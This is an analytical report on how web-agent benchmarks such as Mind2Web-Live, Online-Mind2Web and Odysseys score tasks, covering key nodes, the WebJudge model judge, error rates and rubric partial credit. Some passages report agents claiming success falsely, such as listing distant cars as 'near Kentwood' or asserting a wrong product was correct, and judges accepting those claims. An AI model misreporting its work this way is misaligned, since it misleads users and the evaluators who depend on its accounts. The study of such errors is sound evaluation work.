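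In some runs the reward module relied only on its own judgment. In others it also had a guide to the key nodes and completion conditions, which GPT-4 had written from the annotator's recording. Pan and colleagues call the second setup "human-labeled reward", although no person assessed the runs as they happened.

| Agent | Feedback | Completion rate | Tasks completed | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
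| GPT-4 | none | 46.9% | 22 (16.9%) | 3.77 |
| GPT-4 | from GPT-4 | 42.1% | 18 (13.8%) | 3.07 |
| GPT-4 | from GPT-4, with key nodes | 52.3% | 16 (12.3%) | 3.27 |
| GPT-4 | from GPT-4V | 42.4% | 11 (8.5%) | 3.42 |
| GPT-4 | from GPT-4V, with key nodes | 51.3% | 16 (12.3%) | 2.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | none | 34.6% | 18 (13.8%) | 5.25 |
| GPT-3.5 | from GPT-4 | 36.6% | 14 (10.8%) | 3.73 |
| GPT-3.5 | from GPT-4, with key nodes | 43.6% | 18 (13.8%) | 3.28 |

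Pan and colleagues conclude that feedback helps agents when it draws on human labels, but not otherwise. The completion rates support this, since adding the key nodes raised the rate by 7 to 10 points over unlabeled feedback in all three comparisons. The results were also better than with no feedback.

The task success results fit that conclusion less well. With labeled feedback, GPT-4 reached more key nodes than without it but completed six fewer tasks, while GPT-3.5 completed the same number. No form of feedback in the table increased the number of completed tasks.

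A gap of six tasks out of 130 could be due to chance. If both versions of the GPT-4 agent had the same true success rate and their results were independent, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in three. It would be less likely here because both versions attempted the same tasks. The data are therefore weak evidence that labeled feedback reduces success, and no evidence that it increases it.

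One possible cause is that the reward module also changes when an attempt ends. The attempt stops when the module marks the task as finished, whereas an agent without the module continues until it reaches the step limit. If the module marks a task as finished too early, the agent loses its remaining steps, some of which might have led to the last key node. Pan and colleagues describe overconfident judgments of completion as a problem. They could test this explanation by giving the agent the module's feedback but ignoring its signal to stop.

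Comparing labeled with unlabeled feedback avoids this difficulty, since both use the module to end the attempt. Labels changed the number of completed tasks by −2, +5 and +4 in the three pairs, which is a small gain at best, while the completion rate rose consistently.

The feedback may have raised completion by revealing part of the answer, which is a simpler explanation than better planning. The guide contained the same key nodes that the benchmark later used to score the agent. An agent attempting a new task for a user would have no such guide. The experiment shows what an agent can do with very good hints, and even then GPT-4 finished only about one task in eight.

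The paper also reports a "human alignment score", which was higher with labeled feedback (0.506 for GPT-4) than without labels (0.430). A completed task scores 1 if the agent reports that it is finished and 0.95 if it doesn't. An incomplete attempt scores its completion rate if the agent wrongly reports success, and 80% of that rate if the agent runs out of steps. A higher score isn't clear evidence of better judgment, because an agent that reaches two of three key nodes scores 0.67 if it wrongly reports success but 0.53 if it keeps trying until it runs out of steps.

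### A problem with the baseline

Another table in the same paper makes the no-feedback baseline less certain. It gives results for agents without a reward module on Mind2Web-Live's training set of 438 tasks. GPT-3.5's three figures are identical to those from the sample of 130 tasks. GPT-4's completion rate and efficiency score are also identical, but its success rate is 20.1% instead of 16.9%.

Two different sets of tasks would be very unlikely to produce five matching figures. Judging by the success rates, some of the results labeled as the training set appear to come from the 130-task sample. GPT-3.5's 13.8% is 18 out of 130, and Gemini Pro's 9.23% is 12 out of 130, but no whole number of tasks out of 438 gives either percentage. GPT-4's 20.1% matches 88 out of 438 but no whole number of tasks out of 130.

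The paper doesn't explain the overlap, so the correct baseline for GPT-4 is unclear. Whichever baseline is used, the results don't support the claim of better performance. If 20.1% is right, the drop to 12.3% with labeled feedback is larger than the table of feedback results implies.

### Evidence that intermediate goals can help

A related idea later improved full task success. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that agents built on models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway through nearly half of their attempts. They then had a model divide each request into subgoals and plan around them during the attempt, which raised Gemini's success rate by about 10 points on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena.

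The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute their contrasting results to one cause. Wang and colleagues used a stronger model on hosted sites, and their subgoals guided the agent's planning, whereas Pan and colleagues' module judged actions the agent had already taken. The later result does show that the 2024 failure to raise success doesn't hold for intermediate goals in general.

### Valid routes that annotators missed

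A key node is supposed to lie on every valid route, but an annotator may not know all the routes, a risk Pan and colleagues acknowledge. If an agent completes the task by a route that bypasses a key node, the benchmark marks a correct attempt as a failure.

*NaviQAte* gives the best indication of how often this happens. The researchers judged attempts at the same 104 tasks by hand, reviewing the actions and screenshots, and counted an attempt as successful only if all of them agreed. They also ran Pan and colleagues' agent with GPT-4o mini and judged that it completed 40 of the tasks (38.5%). Pan and colleagues, using key nodes as the test, reported 22 (21.2%) for their agent with the same model.

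Missed routes could explain much of this gap, but the runs took place at different times, and the agent may have changed between them. *NaviQAte*'s rules were also fairly lenient, allowing extra steps after the task was complete. Bias toward the researchers' own system is a less likely cause, because it would normally lower a rival's score. To measure the error properly, people would have to judge the same recorded attempts that were scored using key nodes.

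*NaviQAte* uses human judges because a task can have several valid routes, and it describes the original evaluation as a comparison with one route chosen by a user. That description is accurate for Mind2Web but not quite for Mind2Web-Live, where the annotator's route matters only at the key nodes.

Fixed rules also miss successes on other web benchmarks. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared rule-based results with expert judgments and found that the rules passed only 55.9% of the attempts that experts considered successful, a measure called recall. In one example, a rule required the answer to be exactly "Acadia National Park" and failed an attempt that should have passed. Mind2Web-Live's include and semantic matches should avoid some such errors, so the figure doesn't directly apply to it.

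### Credit for attempts that end in the wrong place

Mind2Web-Live can also count a failed attempt as a success, because it credits a key node when the agent reaches it, even if the agent later undoes that step. Suppose an agent on Rotten Tomatoes selects "Adventure", sorts by popularity, and then clears the genre filter. It had reached all three of the task's key nodes before clearing the filter, but the final list contains movies of every genre.

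Unnecessary actions can cause the same problem. If the agent also restricts the list to movies rated for children, it still passes all three checks, even though many of the movies the user wanted are missing. This mistake is realistic because Pan and colleagues found that language models tend to enter more information than a form needs, which makes the results too narrow. A rule that required the whole address to match could reject unwanted filters, but it would also reject harmless differences in the address.

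A final check that the earlier conditions still hold could fix the problem in the Rotten Tomatoes examples. Neither the completion rate nor the task success rate includes such a check, and Pan and colleagues do not report how many of the attempts scored as successful a person would have marked as failures.

### Equal credit for unequal steps

Every key node counts equally. Suppose an agent opens the list of movies now in theaters, filters it by adventure and sorts it by popularity. If the rules for genre and order check only those parts of the address, the agent reaches two of three key nodes and has a completion rate of 66.7%. Agent C has the same score, although its list, with the right adventure movies in the wrong order, would be much more useful to a user.

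*WebArena-Pro* (2026) deals with this by recording which requirements depend on others. All its requirements have equal weight, but if one fails, those that depend on it fail too. If the two filters depended on opening the right list, the agent with the movies now in theaters would score zero and C would still score two out of three.

The number of key nodes also varies with the website. When the URL doesn't reflect an action, the annotation instructions require a separate key node for each necessary click. The same request could therefore have two key nodes on one site and five on another, and the five-node version would count more in the pooled completion rate. So the completion rate is a reasonable way to compare agents on the same tasks, but a poor measure of how much of a user's work an agent has done.

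### Rules that cannot adapt

Pan and colleagues also note that a stored rule can't adjust to circumstances. Their example is a request to book a flight to Hawaii next month if the weather is good. The annotator couldn't know the weather in advance, so scoring the task would require checking the forecast to determine whether the agent should book. They suggest rules that run code or use current data, or a model as judge, though the model's errors would then affect the score.

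Stored rules also break when websites change, which is later researchers' main criticism. Xue and colleagues, who made Online-Mind2Web, describe key nodes as limited by annotation quality, sensitive to page updates and hard to scale. They also object that the benchmark has only about 100 tasks. That figure covers only the test set, not the other 438 tasks, but published scores mostly come from the test set. Dong and colleagues also call such rules brittle and say they need continuous maintenance.

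Scoring with key nodes is harder to scale than using a model judge, which needs only the wording of the task. For each new task, one person must record it and mark the key nodes, two more must review them, and later repairs add to the work. But stored rules, except those that use semantic matching, always score the same behavior the same way, and anyone can check why an agent failed.

### How later researchers used the benchmark

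Later papers kept Mind2Web-Live's tasks but often changed which ones they ran or how they decided success.

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) tested an agent that predicts the result of each possible action before choosing one. The paper used all 104 test tasks, on 69 websites, and counted a task as completed only if the agent reached every key node. The agent completed 25.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.2% for an agent without these predictions. The gain is five tasks, which is too few to be convincing without the agent's results on other benchmarks.

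*Explorer* also used key nodes, but kept only the 83 tasks whose websites were still accessible. Its smaller model completed 18.1% of them, which the paper compares with 15.4% for GPT-3.5, a figure from Pan and colleagues' tests on all 104 tasks. If *Explorer*'s model had failed the 21 excluded tasks, its success rate would have been 14.4%, so the claimed lead could depend on the choice of tasks.

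*Explorer* also reports how often agents came close. GPT-4o reached every key node on 25.3% of the 83 tasks and missed at most one on 44.6%, so it failed 16 tasks because of a single key node. Some of these may be near misses by the agent, such as finding clothes in the right size but the wrong color. Others may be errors in the rules, and the two can't be told apart from the score alone.

*WebEvolver* (2025) dropped key nodes because they could mark valid attempts as failures. It had GPT-4o judge each whole attempt instead. Blocked or unavailable websites reduced its test to 53 tasks, about half the original set.

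| Evaluation | Tasks | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, later results | 104 | every key node | GPT-4o: 28.8% |
| *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* | 104 | every key node | 20.2% without predictions, 25.0% with them |
| *Explorer* | 83 | every key node | GPT-4o: 25.3% |
| *WebEvolver* | 53 | verdict by GPT-4o | GPT-4o: 20.8%; best system: 28.3% |
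| *NaviQAte* | 104 | verdict by people | Pan and colleagues' agent: 38.5%; *NaviQAte*: 44.2% |

These percentages can't be ranked against each other, even though they are reported under the same benchmark name. GPT-4o did not score higher with *WebEvolver*'s changed scoring method than it had elsewhere with key nodes, but *WebEvolver* also used different agent software and tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is stricter.

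In December 2024, Pan and colleagues described their leaderboard as "still far from saturation". By then Google had begun blocking searches by browser agents, and the project told users to run searches through Google's API instead. iMeanAI, the company behind the benchmark, keeps a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face that dates from October 31, 2024. If its tasks have expired at the rate of 5% to 12% a year that Pan and colleagues' checks imply, and nobody has replaced them, roughly 10 to 25 of the 104 test tasks were impossible by late 2026.

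## How does Online-Mind2Web decide whether a task was done?

In Online-Mind2Web, an agent attempts a task on the live website, then a language model or human reviewers look through its screenshots and actions and decide whether it succeeded. The benchmark has no recorded route for the agent to match and no key nodes for it to reach. The human verdict is the standard, and WebJudge, the model judge that Xue and colleagues built for the benchmark, is a cheaper substitute that gives the same verdict on about 86% of attempts.

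### Half of WebVoyager with a Google search

By early 2025, many developers of web agents were reporting scores on WebVoyager, some of them close to 90%. Xue and colleagues thought these scores overstated what agents could do, partly because of where the tasks came from. To build *WebVoyager*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) rewrote some Mind2Web tasks, had GPT-4 Turbo generate more from them, and checked the results by hand. Many of the resulting tasks need little navigation.

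Xue and colleagues built a deliberately simple agent that wrote a Google query, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there, without using any of the website's own controls. On samples of 100 tasks from each benchmark, it solved 51% of the WebVoyager tasks and 22% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A benchmark that gives half its marks for searching Google is a poor test of whether an agent can operate a website, even though searching is a sensible way for a user to find an answer. Online-Mind2Web also has this problem, since the simple agent solved nearly half of its easy tasks, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. That is a good reason for the rule that agents must start at the named website and not at Google.

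### The 300 tasks

Most of the 300 tasks come from Mind2Web or Mind2Web-Live, and the rest are new. Xue and colleagues picked Mind2Web tasks that differed from each other as much as possible and dropped any with more than one reasonable reading.

Online-Mind2Web includes new tasks written for high-traffic websites, and some go beyond finding and filtering. Examples include making a meme on Imgur with a frog in the background and a given caption, solving the first trending puzzle on Chess.com, and finding the open issue with the most comments in GitHub's top trending project of the week. The right result for the last two changes from week to week, so a stored answer would soon be wrong.

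The difficulty levels depend on how many steps a human annotator needed.

| Level | Human steps | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 or fewer | 83 |
| Medium | 6 to 10 | 143 |
| Hard | 11 or more | 74 |

The difficulty levels match how hard agents find the tasks. In the 2025 tests, the average success rate of six agents fell by 31.6 points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 points from medium to hard. The benchmark also uses step counts to measure efficiency, dividing the agent's steps by the human's and averaging over the tasks the agent completed. Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, while most of the other agents took about as many as a person.

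### Verdicts by people

Xue and colleagues ran six agents on all 300 tasks, for roughly 1,800 attempts. At least two human annotators judged each attempt from the task description, the actions and the screenshots. If they disagreed, a third decided.

People don't always agree about whether a task was done. For *AgentRewardBench*, a second annotator reviewed one agent's attempts at WebArena tasks and gave the same verdict as the first on 89.3% of them. Agreement was lower on Online-Mind2Web itself. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), two annotators agreed on the outcome of 84 of 106 attempts (79%). WebJudge's 86% agreement with human labels should be compared with these figures, although a panel with a tie-breaker should give steadier labels than one person.

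Human review is also slow and expensive. The OSU NLP Group has outsourced it to a company, and a leaderboard submission now needs both a WebJudge score and a paid human evaluation. The company charges $3,500 to review all 300 attempts, according to Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*. A developer who wants to test every new version of an agent is likely to use WebJudge for most of them.

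### How WebJudge reaches a verdict

One task is to browse used Mercedes-Benz cars from model years 2004 to 2012 on the car-pricing site KBB and sort them by highest price. WebJudge decides in three steps whether the task was done.

It begins by listing the task's key points. Its instructions forbid adding requirements that the user didn't state, and they say to treat words such as "cheapest" and "highest-rated" as requiring the site's sorting or filtering controls. For the KBB task, the list would be something like "used cars, Mercedes-Benz, 2004 to 2012, sorted by highest price."

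The model then describes each screenshot separately and scores it from 1 to 5 for how much evidence it contains about the key points. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that score 3 or more. KBB's home page would probably score low, and a results page showing the chosen years would score high. This step matters most for long attempts. Operator's attempts often run to more than 100 screenshots, which is too many for a model to examine well at once.

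Finally, the model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots with its notes on them, and the full list of actions. It writes out its reasoning and returns "success" or "failure".

Operator failed the KBB task because it set the year range to 2001–2012. The instructions for the final step require a filter to match the requested range exactly, and they include this error, with the same years, as an example. The rules were therefore probably written with the benchmark's own tasks in mind, and WebJudge may do somewhat worse on other tasks.

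Several other rules concern the way an agent narrows down the results:

- Typing all the requirements into a search box is a failure, because the results might not all meet them.
- Choosing a filter without applying it is a failure.
- A correct search that finds nothing is a success.
- If the page already shows every item, the agent may pick the cheapest without sorting.

WebJudge therefore doesn't accept every route to a result. An agent that typed "boys' infant pajamas under $40" into a shop's search box might well find what the user wanted but still fail. This strictness is easier to defend when the user asks to browse a list, because every item on the list then has to qualify.

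WebJudge calls the model once for each screenshot, once for the key points and once for the verdict. To cut the cost, Xue and colleagues trained a small open model, WebJudge-7B, to select the screenshots, which leaves two calls to a larger model. They trained it on attempts by three of the six agents. On attempts by the other three, the verdicts matched human judgments 86.0% of the time on average, compared with 84.1% when OpenAI's o4-mini handled every step. WebJudge-7B had seen other agents attempt the same tasks, so this result doesn't show how well it would work on new tasks.

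### Why WebJudge ignores the agent's answer

WebJudge doesn't read the agent's final answer, unlike the judge that He and colleagues made for WebVoyager, which reads it along with the screenshots. This is partly because some agents, such as SeeAct, don't return an answer, but mainly because the answers are often wrong and a judge tends to accept them as correct.

In one of Xue and colleagues' examples, the task was to see Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan. Browser Use listed cars "near Kentwood", but they were in Wisconsin and California. A judge that relied on this reply could easily pass the attempt. The OSU NLP Group tells entrants that the history WebJudge reads should include only the agent's actions, such as clicks and typed text, and nothing else the agent wrote.

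Other researchers have found the same weakness. In one example from *AgentRewardBench*, an agent was asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second item in the first row and wrote that this was the right one, and the judge agreed. In a larger study, *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 27 models judged 1,019 attempts on websites, phones and desktop computers. Changing which screenshots a judge received moved its accuracy by less than half a point. Removing both the agent's written reasoning and its list of actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, and by several times that on web tasks. Removing the reasoning alone lowered it by only 1.8 points. WebJudge's choice to keep the actions and drop the agent's commentary fits these results well.

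But for some tasks, the user wants an answer. One task is to find the baggage allowance in economy class on Qatar Airways. If an agent opens the correct page but tells the user the wrong weight, WebJudge can't detect the mistake because it is given the page but not the reply. Rosset and colleagues report a case in which an agent found the right page of New York subway maps but never gave the user the list of maps. The Online-Mind2Web score is therefore closer to a measure of navigation than of whether the user got a correct reply.

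### How often the judges agree with people

Xue and colleagues compared WebJudge with three earlier judges on the same attempts. The table gives each judge's average agreement rate with human annotators, in percent.

| Judge | What it reads | With GPT-4o | With o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrek's judge | the agent's reasoning, among other things | 66.9 | |
| WebVoyager's judge | all screenshots and the final answer | 73.9 | 78.7 |
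| Autonomous Evaluation | the last screenshot and the actions | 79.4 | 79.5 |
| WebJudge | selected screenshots and the actions | 83.6 | 85.7 |

The averages cover three agents for AgentTrek's judge and five for WebVoyager's judge, because the other agents don't produce the text these judges need.

The earlier judges did especially badly on long attempts. With GPT-4o, the judge given only the last screenshot matched human judgments on 71.7% of Operator's attempts, compared with 81.8% for WebJudge. A filter that the agent set 40 steps earlier may not be visible in that last screenshot. WebVoyager's judge is given every screenshot and has to find the few that matter.

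He and colleagues reported 85.3% agreement for their judge in 2024, compared with 73.9% in this table. Their agent could take at most 15 steps, so the judge had few screenshots to read. With so few, the judge did better when it saw them all, and agreement rose from 75.3% with only the last screenshot to 85.3%.

The choice of judge model also changes the score. He et al. had three models judge the same attempts by an agent running on GPT-4V. Claude 3 Opus judged 55.1% of them successful, GPT-4V 57.1% and GPT-4o 63.0%. Claude 3 Opus rated the agent running on Claude 3 Opus highest, while the other two judges rated it lowest. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4V, and *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) uses GPT-4o in its place. GPT-4o's scores may be several points higher than the old ones for the same quality of work.

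### What an agreement rate hides

An agreement rate doesn't distinguish between passing a failed attempt and failing a successful one. The published figures contain enough information to separate the two. Suppose people passed *H* attempts, the judge passed *J*, and they gave different verdicts on *D*. Each wrong pass adds one to *J*, each wrong failure takes one away, and both add one to *D*. It follows that

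wrong passes = (*D* + *J* − *H*) / 2

wrong failures = (*D* − *J* + *H*) / 2.

For Claude Computer Use 3.7, human reviewers judged 56.3% of the 300 attempts successful, WebJudge with o4-mini judged 47.3% successful, and the two agreed on 82.3%. Rounded to whole tasks, these percentages give *H* = 169, *J* = 142 and *D* = 53. WebJudge therefore accepted 13 attempts that the reviewers had rejected, and rejected 40 that they had accepted. The same calculation works for the other agents.

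| Agent | Passed by people | Passed by WebJudge (o4-mini) | Different verdicts | Wrong passes | Wrong failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 92 | 90 | 44 | 21 | 23 |
| Agent-E | 84 | 81 | 41 | 19 | 22 |
| Browser Use | 90 | 78 | 32 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 87 | 72 | 39 | 12 | 27 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 169 | 142 | 53 | 13 | 40 |
| Operator | 184 | 175 | 49 | 20 | 29 |

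For SeeAct, WebJudge's count of successful tasks differs from the human count by only two, even though 44 of its verdicts were wrong, because the wrong passes and wrong failures nearly cancel. This is why Xue and colleagues can report an average gap of only 3.8 points between WebJudge's success rates and the human ones while about one verdict in seven is wrong. Such errors do little harm to an average, but they matter a great deal to anyone who uses the verdicts to choose training examples.

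Across all six agents, WebJudge passed 95 of the 1,094 attempts that people judged to be failures (9%) and failed 163 of the 706 that they judged to be successes (23%). Wrongly rejecting successes lowers the scores of good agents most, because they have more successes to reject. If the same rates held for an agent that completed 95% of the tasks, WebJudge would report a success rate of about 73%.

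GPT-4o errs in the other direction as a judge, passing too many attempts. People passed 61.3% of Operator's attempts and GPT-4o passed 71.8%. They agreed on 81.8% of attempts, which implies about 43 wrong passes and 12 wrong failures. Changing the model inside WebJudge moves Operator's score by 13.5 points, more than twice the five-point gap that people found between Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7. The OSU NLP Group requires o4-mini partly for this reason. Repeating the test with the same model changes the score much less, with a standard deviation of about one point over three runs.

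When most attempts fail, agreement rates also overstate how well a judge can tell success from failure. Human graders marked 70% of Browser Use's attempts as failures, so a judge that marked every attempt as a failure would agree with them 70% of the time. AgentTrek's judge agreed with human graders less often than that, 66.9% of the time on the three agents it could score.

### The test on AgentRewardBench

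Xue and colleagues also tested WebJudge on the 1,302 expert-labeled attempts in *AgentRewardBench*, which come from four models on five benchmarks, including WebArena. Recall is again the share of attempts the experts passed that WebJudge also passed, and precision is the share of attempts WebJudge passed that the experts also passed. The last column is the average absolute difference, in percentage points, between the success rates that WebJudge and the experts gave each agent.

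| Judge | Precision | Recall | Gap in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own hand-written rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 9.8 |
| Best earlier model judge (GPT-4o) | 69.8% | 83.1% | 8.1 |
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 73.7% | 71.2% | 5.9 |
| WebJudge-7B | 75.7% | 58.0% | 6.0 |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 82.0% | 47.8% | 10.5 |

The hand-written rules had the highest precision, so an attempt they mark as successful usually is. But because they miss so many successes, they can rank agents in the wrong order. On WebArena, the rules ranked an agent running on Qwen2.5-VL above one running on GPT-4o, while the experts scored the GPT-4o agent nine points higher.

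WebJudge with o4-mini, which the leaderboard requires, missed even more successes than the rules did and had the largest gap in success rate, while WebJudge with GPT-4o had the smallest. The best model for one set of tasks is evidently not the best for another, so a developer who uses WebJudge elsewhere would have to check it against human judgments again. The test also departed from the rules for Online-Mind2Web by letting WebJudge read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions.

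The experts' labels are also open to dispute. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 attempts that the experts had passed and would have failed 8 of them. In one of the 8, the agent was supposed to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one with a phone screenshot. If many of the experts' passes are wrong, every judge's recall in the table is unreliable, and a strict judge looks worse than it should.

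The benchmarks' rules can also make the opposite error and fail an attempt that succeeded. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 93 attempts from the same collection that the rules had failed. Eight were successes, and in 5 more the agent never had a fair chance, for example because of a broken search engine or a CAPTCHA. Of the 24 attempts from WorkArena, where a program inspects the stored records, the failure verdict was upheld in 23 and one case was unclear.

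### Verifiers in 2026

The 2026 studies are less favorable to WebJudge. Rosset and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase, built a competitor called the Universal Verifier. It first writes a rubric from the task alone, so that the agent's behavior can't influence the requirements. It then scores every screenshot against every rubric item and keeps the most relevant ones for each item, whereas WebJudge selects screenshots once for the whole task. It also checks each item twice, once from the agent's text and once with the screenshots, to catch claims that the screenshots don't support. Unlike WebJudge, it considers the final answer.

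They compared the judges on 140 attempts from Microsoft's WebTailBench and 106 from Online-Mind2Web, all by the Fara-7B agent. The false-positive rate is the share of human-rejected attempts that the judge passed, and the false-negative rate is the share of human-approved attempts that the judge failed. Each cell gives the false-positive rate, then the false-negative rate, in percent.

| Judge | Model | WebTailBench | Online-Mind2Web |
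|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45 / 24 | 60 / 12 |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10 / 44 | 28 / 18 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22 / 33 | 40 / 12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7 / 57 | 26 / 29 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1 / 32 | 8 / 31 |

Both older judges became stricter with a newer model, so they passed fewer failed attempts but also rejected more successful ones. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design. The Online-Mind2Web result is better evidence for this than the WebTailBench result, because they developed the verifier on the WebTailBench attempts.

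WebJudge's false-positive rate of 40% is far above the 9% implied by Xue and colleagues' figures, and part of the difference probably comes from the labels. Rosset and colleagues' annotators gave a verdict, then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning, and could change their minds. They changed 34 verdicts on outcomes, 31 of them from success to failure. The Universal Verifier's false-negative rate was 62% when measured against their first verdicts and 35% against their later ones. The 31% in the table is much closer to the later figure, so the comparison appears to use labels that the Universal Verifier had influenced. If so, some of WebJudge's false positives would be attempts that the annotators had also passed at first.

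However, many of those changes were corrections. One annotator passed an attempt to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 within certain limits because the agent had set all the filters correctly. The verifier found a cheaper car in the same results. WebJudge's rules concentrate on filters, so it could easily miss this kind of error.

The sample may also be unusual. The rates imply that people passed about 17 of the 106 attempts and WebJudge passed about 51 (48%), but WebJudge passed only 32.2% on Fara-7B's full run of the benchmark. A sample with an unusually large share of WebJudge's passes would raise its false-positive rate. On the full run, that rate was 23%, measured against the Universal Verifier's verdicts.

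In *StructAgent* (2026), a judge modeled on WebJudge and running on the open model Qwen3.5-27B agreed with people on 129 of 150 attempts at Mind2Web tasks (86.0%), close to the original findings. It wrongly passed 7 attempts and wrongly failed 14. But agreement may fall as agents improve. WebJudge's false-positive rate on Online-Mind2Web, again measured against the Universal Verifier, was 23% for Fara-7B and 49% for an agent running on GPT-5, a much stronger model.

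The same pattern appears in coding. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) had fixed judges assess 35 versions of a coding agent on 250 software problems, and used tests to determine which solutions worked. On the same problems, the judges accepted failed solutions 21 to 26 percentage points more often for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. A stronger agent's failures may look more like successes. Xue and colleagues measured WebJudge's agreement on agents that completed between 28% and 61% of the tasks, so the 85.7% agreement they found may not hold for the agents of late 2026.

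Better models haven't removed the problem. The most accurate of the 27 judges in Sun and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 89.7% of attempts. It was right on 69.7% of the 284 hardest, about the same as a judge that failed every attempt, since 70% of them were failures. Across all the judges, wrong passes outnumbered wrong failures three to one. In Xue and colleagues' tests, WebJudge with o4-mini made more wrong failures than wrong passes, perhaps because of its strict rules about filters. A majority vote of Sun and colleagues' three best judges added only about one percentage point of accuracy, as they tended to make the same mistakes.

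A judge could also gather its own evidence instead of relying on what the agent recorded. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that checks the agent's report of success by opening files, querying databases and taking new screenshots after the attempt. In OSWorld, a hosted desktop environment, its false-positive rate was 13.9%, half the 27.9% of a judge that used the same model but made a single pass over the record. The verifier declined to decide on 22% of the attempts, which the researchers counted as failures. The testers of a live benchmark can't inspect a public website in this way. If an agent says it has added a blazer to a shop's wishlist, the judge has only the agent's screenshots and actions as evidence.

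## How do newer benchmarks credit partial work on long tasks?

Newer benchmarks for long tasks split each task into a list of requirements, called a rubric, and a judge checks each requirement separately. Most report both how much of the rubric the agent satisfied and how often it satisfied the whole rubric.

A single pass-or-fail score is less informative as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time but never recovers from a mistake would fail about 80% of eighty-step tasks, and all the failed attempts would get the same score however far they got.

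Partial credit shows how far an agent got, but a failed attempt can still receive full credit. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) gives an example from office work. Three attempts at a sales spreadsheet failed the official test but met three, five and nine of the task's nine requirements. In the last attempt, the record of the agent's work supported every requirement, but the test still rejected the saved file.

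### How Odysseys builds its rubrics

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 long tasks for agents to attempt on live websites. The researchers recruited 248 people in the United States and Britain to label sessions from their own browsing histories, and kept 696 of the 2,380 sessions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 combined related sessions into 90 longer tasks and expanded single sessions into 80 hard ones. The researchers wrote the other 30.

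In one of the easy tasks, the agent helps someone set up a kitchen. It has to find a recipe for roasted Brussels sprouts with Parmesan and balsamic vinegar, and note the oven temperature and cooking time. It then checks whether Le Creuset sells a 5.5-quart Dutch oven in light green, and finds a YouTube video on whether a dishwasher needs an air gap. It must keep all three pages open in separate tabs.

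GPT-5.4 usually wrote the rubric along with the task. Each item is a requirement with a description of how to verify it. For example, one item for the kitchen task is to confirm on the product page whether the 5.5-quart size comes in light green. One of the researchers checked every item, and a language model with web search compared the items with the live sites. Each task has 3 to 12 items, with an average of 6.1.

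Some of the requirements are there to help the judge check results. Jang and colleagues had a model rewrite the requests to include results visible in the browser, such as open tabs or items in a cart. An agent that finds everything but closes a tab can therefore lose credit, even though many users wouldn't mind.

The judge is a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It evaluates each rubric item in a separate call, using the full list of actions and every screenshot in order, and returns "success" or "failure". Filters count only if their effect is visible in the results. If a CAPTCHA or a refused connection keeps the agent from meeting a requirement, the item fails.

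Suppose the kitchen task has six items and the agent meets all but the one about the video. Its average score is 5/6, or 0.83, and its all-items score is 0. An agent that did this on every task would average 83% and complete no tasks. Another agent that completed eight tasks in ten and met no items on the other two would average 80%, but most users would prefer it.

### What agents scored on Odysseys

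Jang and colleagues published these results in April 2026. The table also shows the share of the same attempts that passed WebJudge, the model judge from Online-Mind2Web.

| Model | Average score | All items met | Passed by WebJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.9% | 44.5% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.4% | 33.5% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 31.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 42.6% | 13.5% | 18.0% |
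| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.4% | 10.5% | 15.5% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 10.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The average score is most useful on the hard tasks, which models rarely complete. GPT-5.4 met every item on 4 of the 109 hard tasks and Opus 4.6 on 12, counts too small for a reliable comparison. Their average scores across all 109 were 33.8% and 53.2%, a clearer gap. Opus 4.6 completed 98% of the easy tasks, which leaves little partial work to measure.

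These scores depend heavily on the limit of 100 steps per attempt. Using all 100 takes Opus 4.6 about 30 minutes and $2.50. When Jang and colleagues raised the limit to 200, Opus 4.6 completed 76.5% of the tasks. The smaller Qwen model, tested on 76 hard tasks with the longer limit, completed one and gained nothing from the extra steps.

To measure efficiency, Jang and colleagues also divide each attempt's rubric score by its number of steps and average the results. GPT-5.4 mini scored 1.12% per step, close to GPT-5.4 (1.15%) and above Opus 4.6 (1.06%), although it completed far fewer tasks. Like the efficiency score in Mind2Web-Live, this measure can make an agent that stops early look better than it is.

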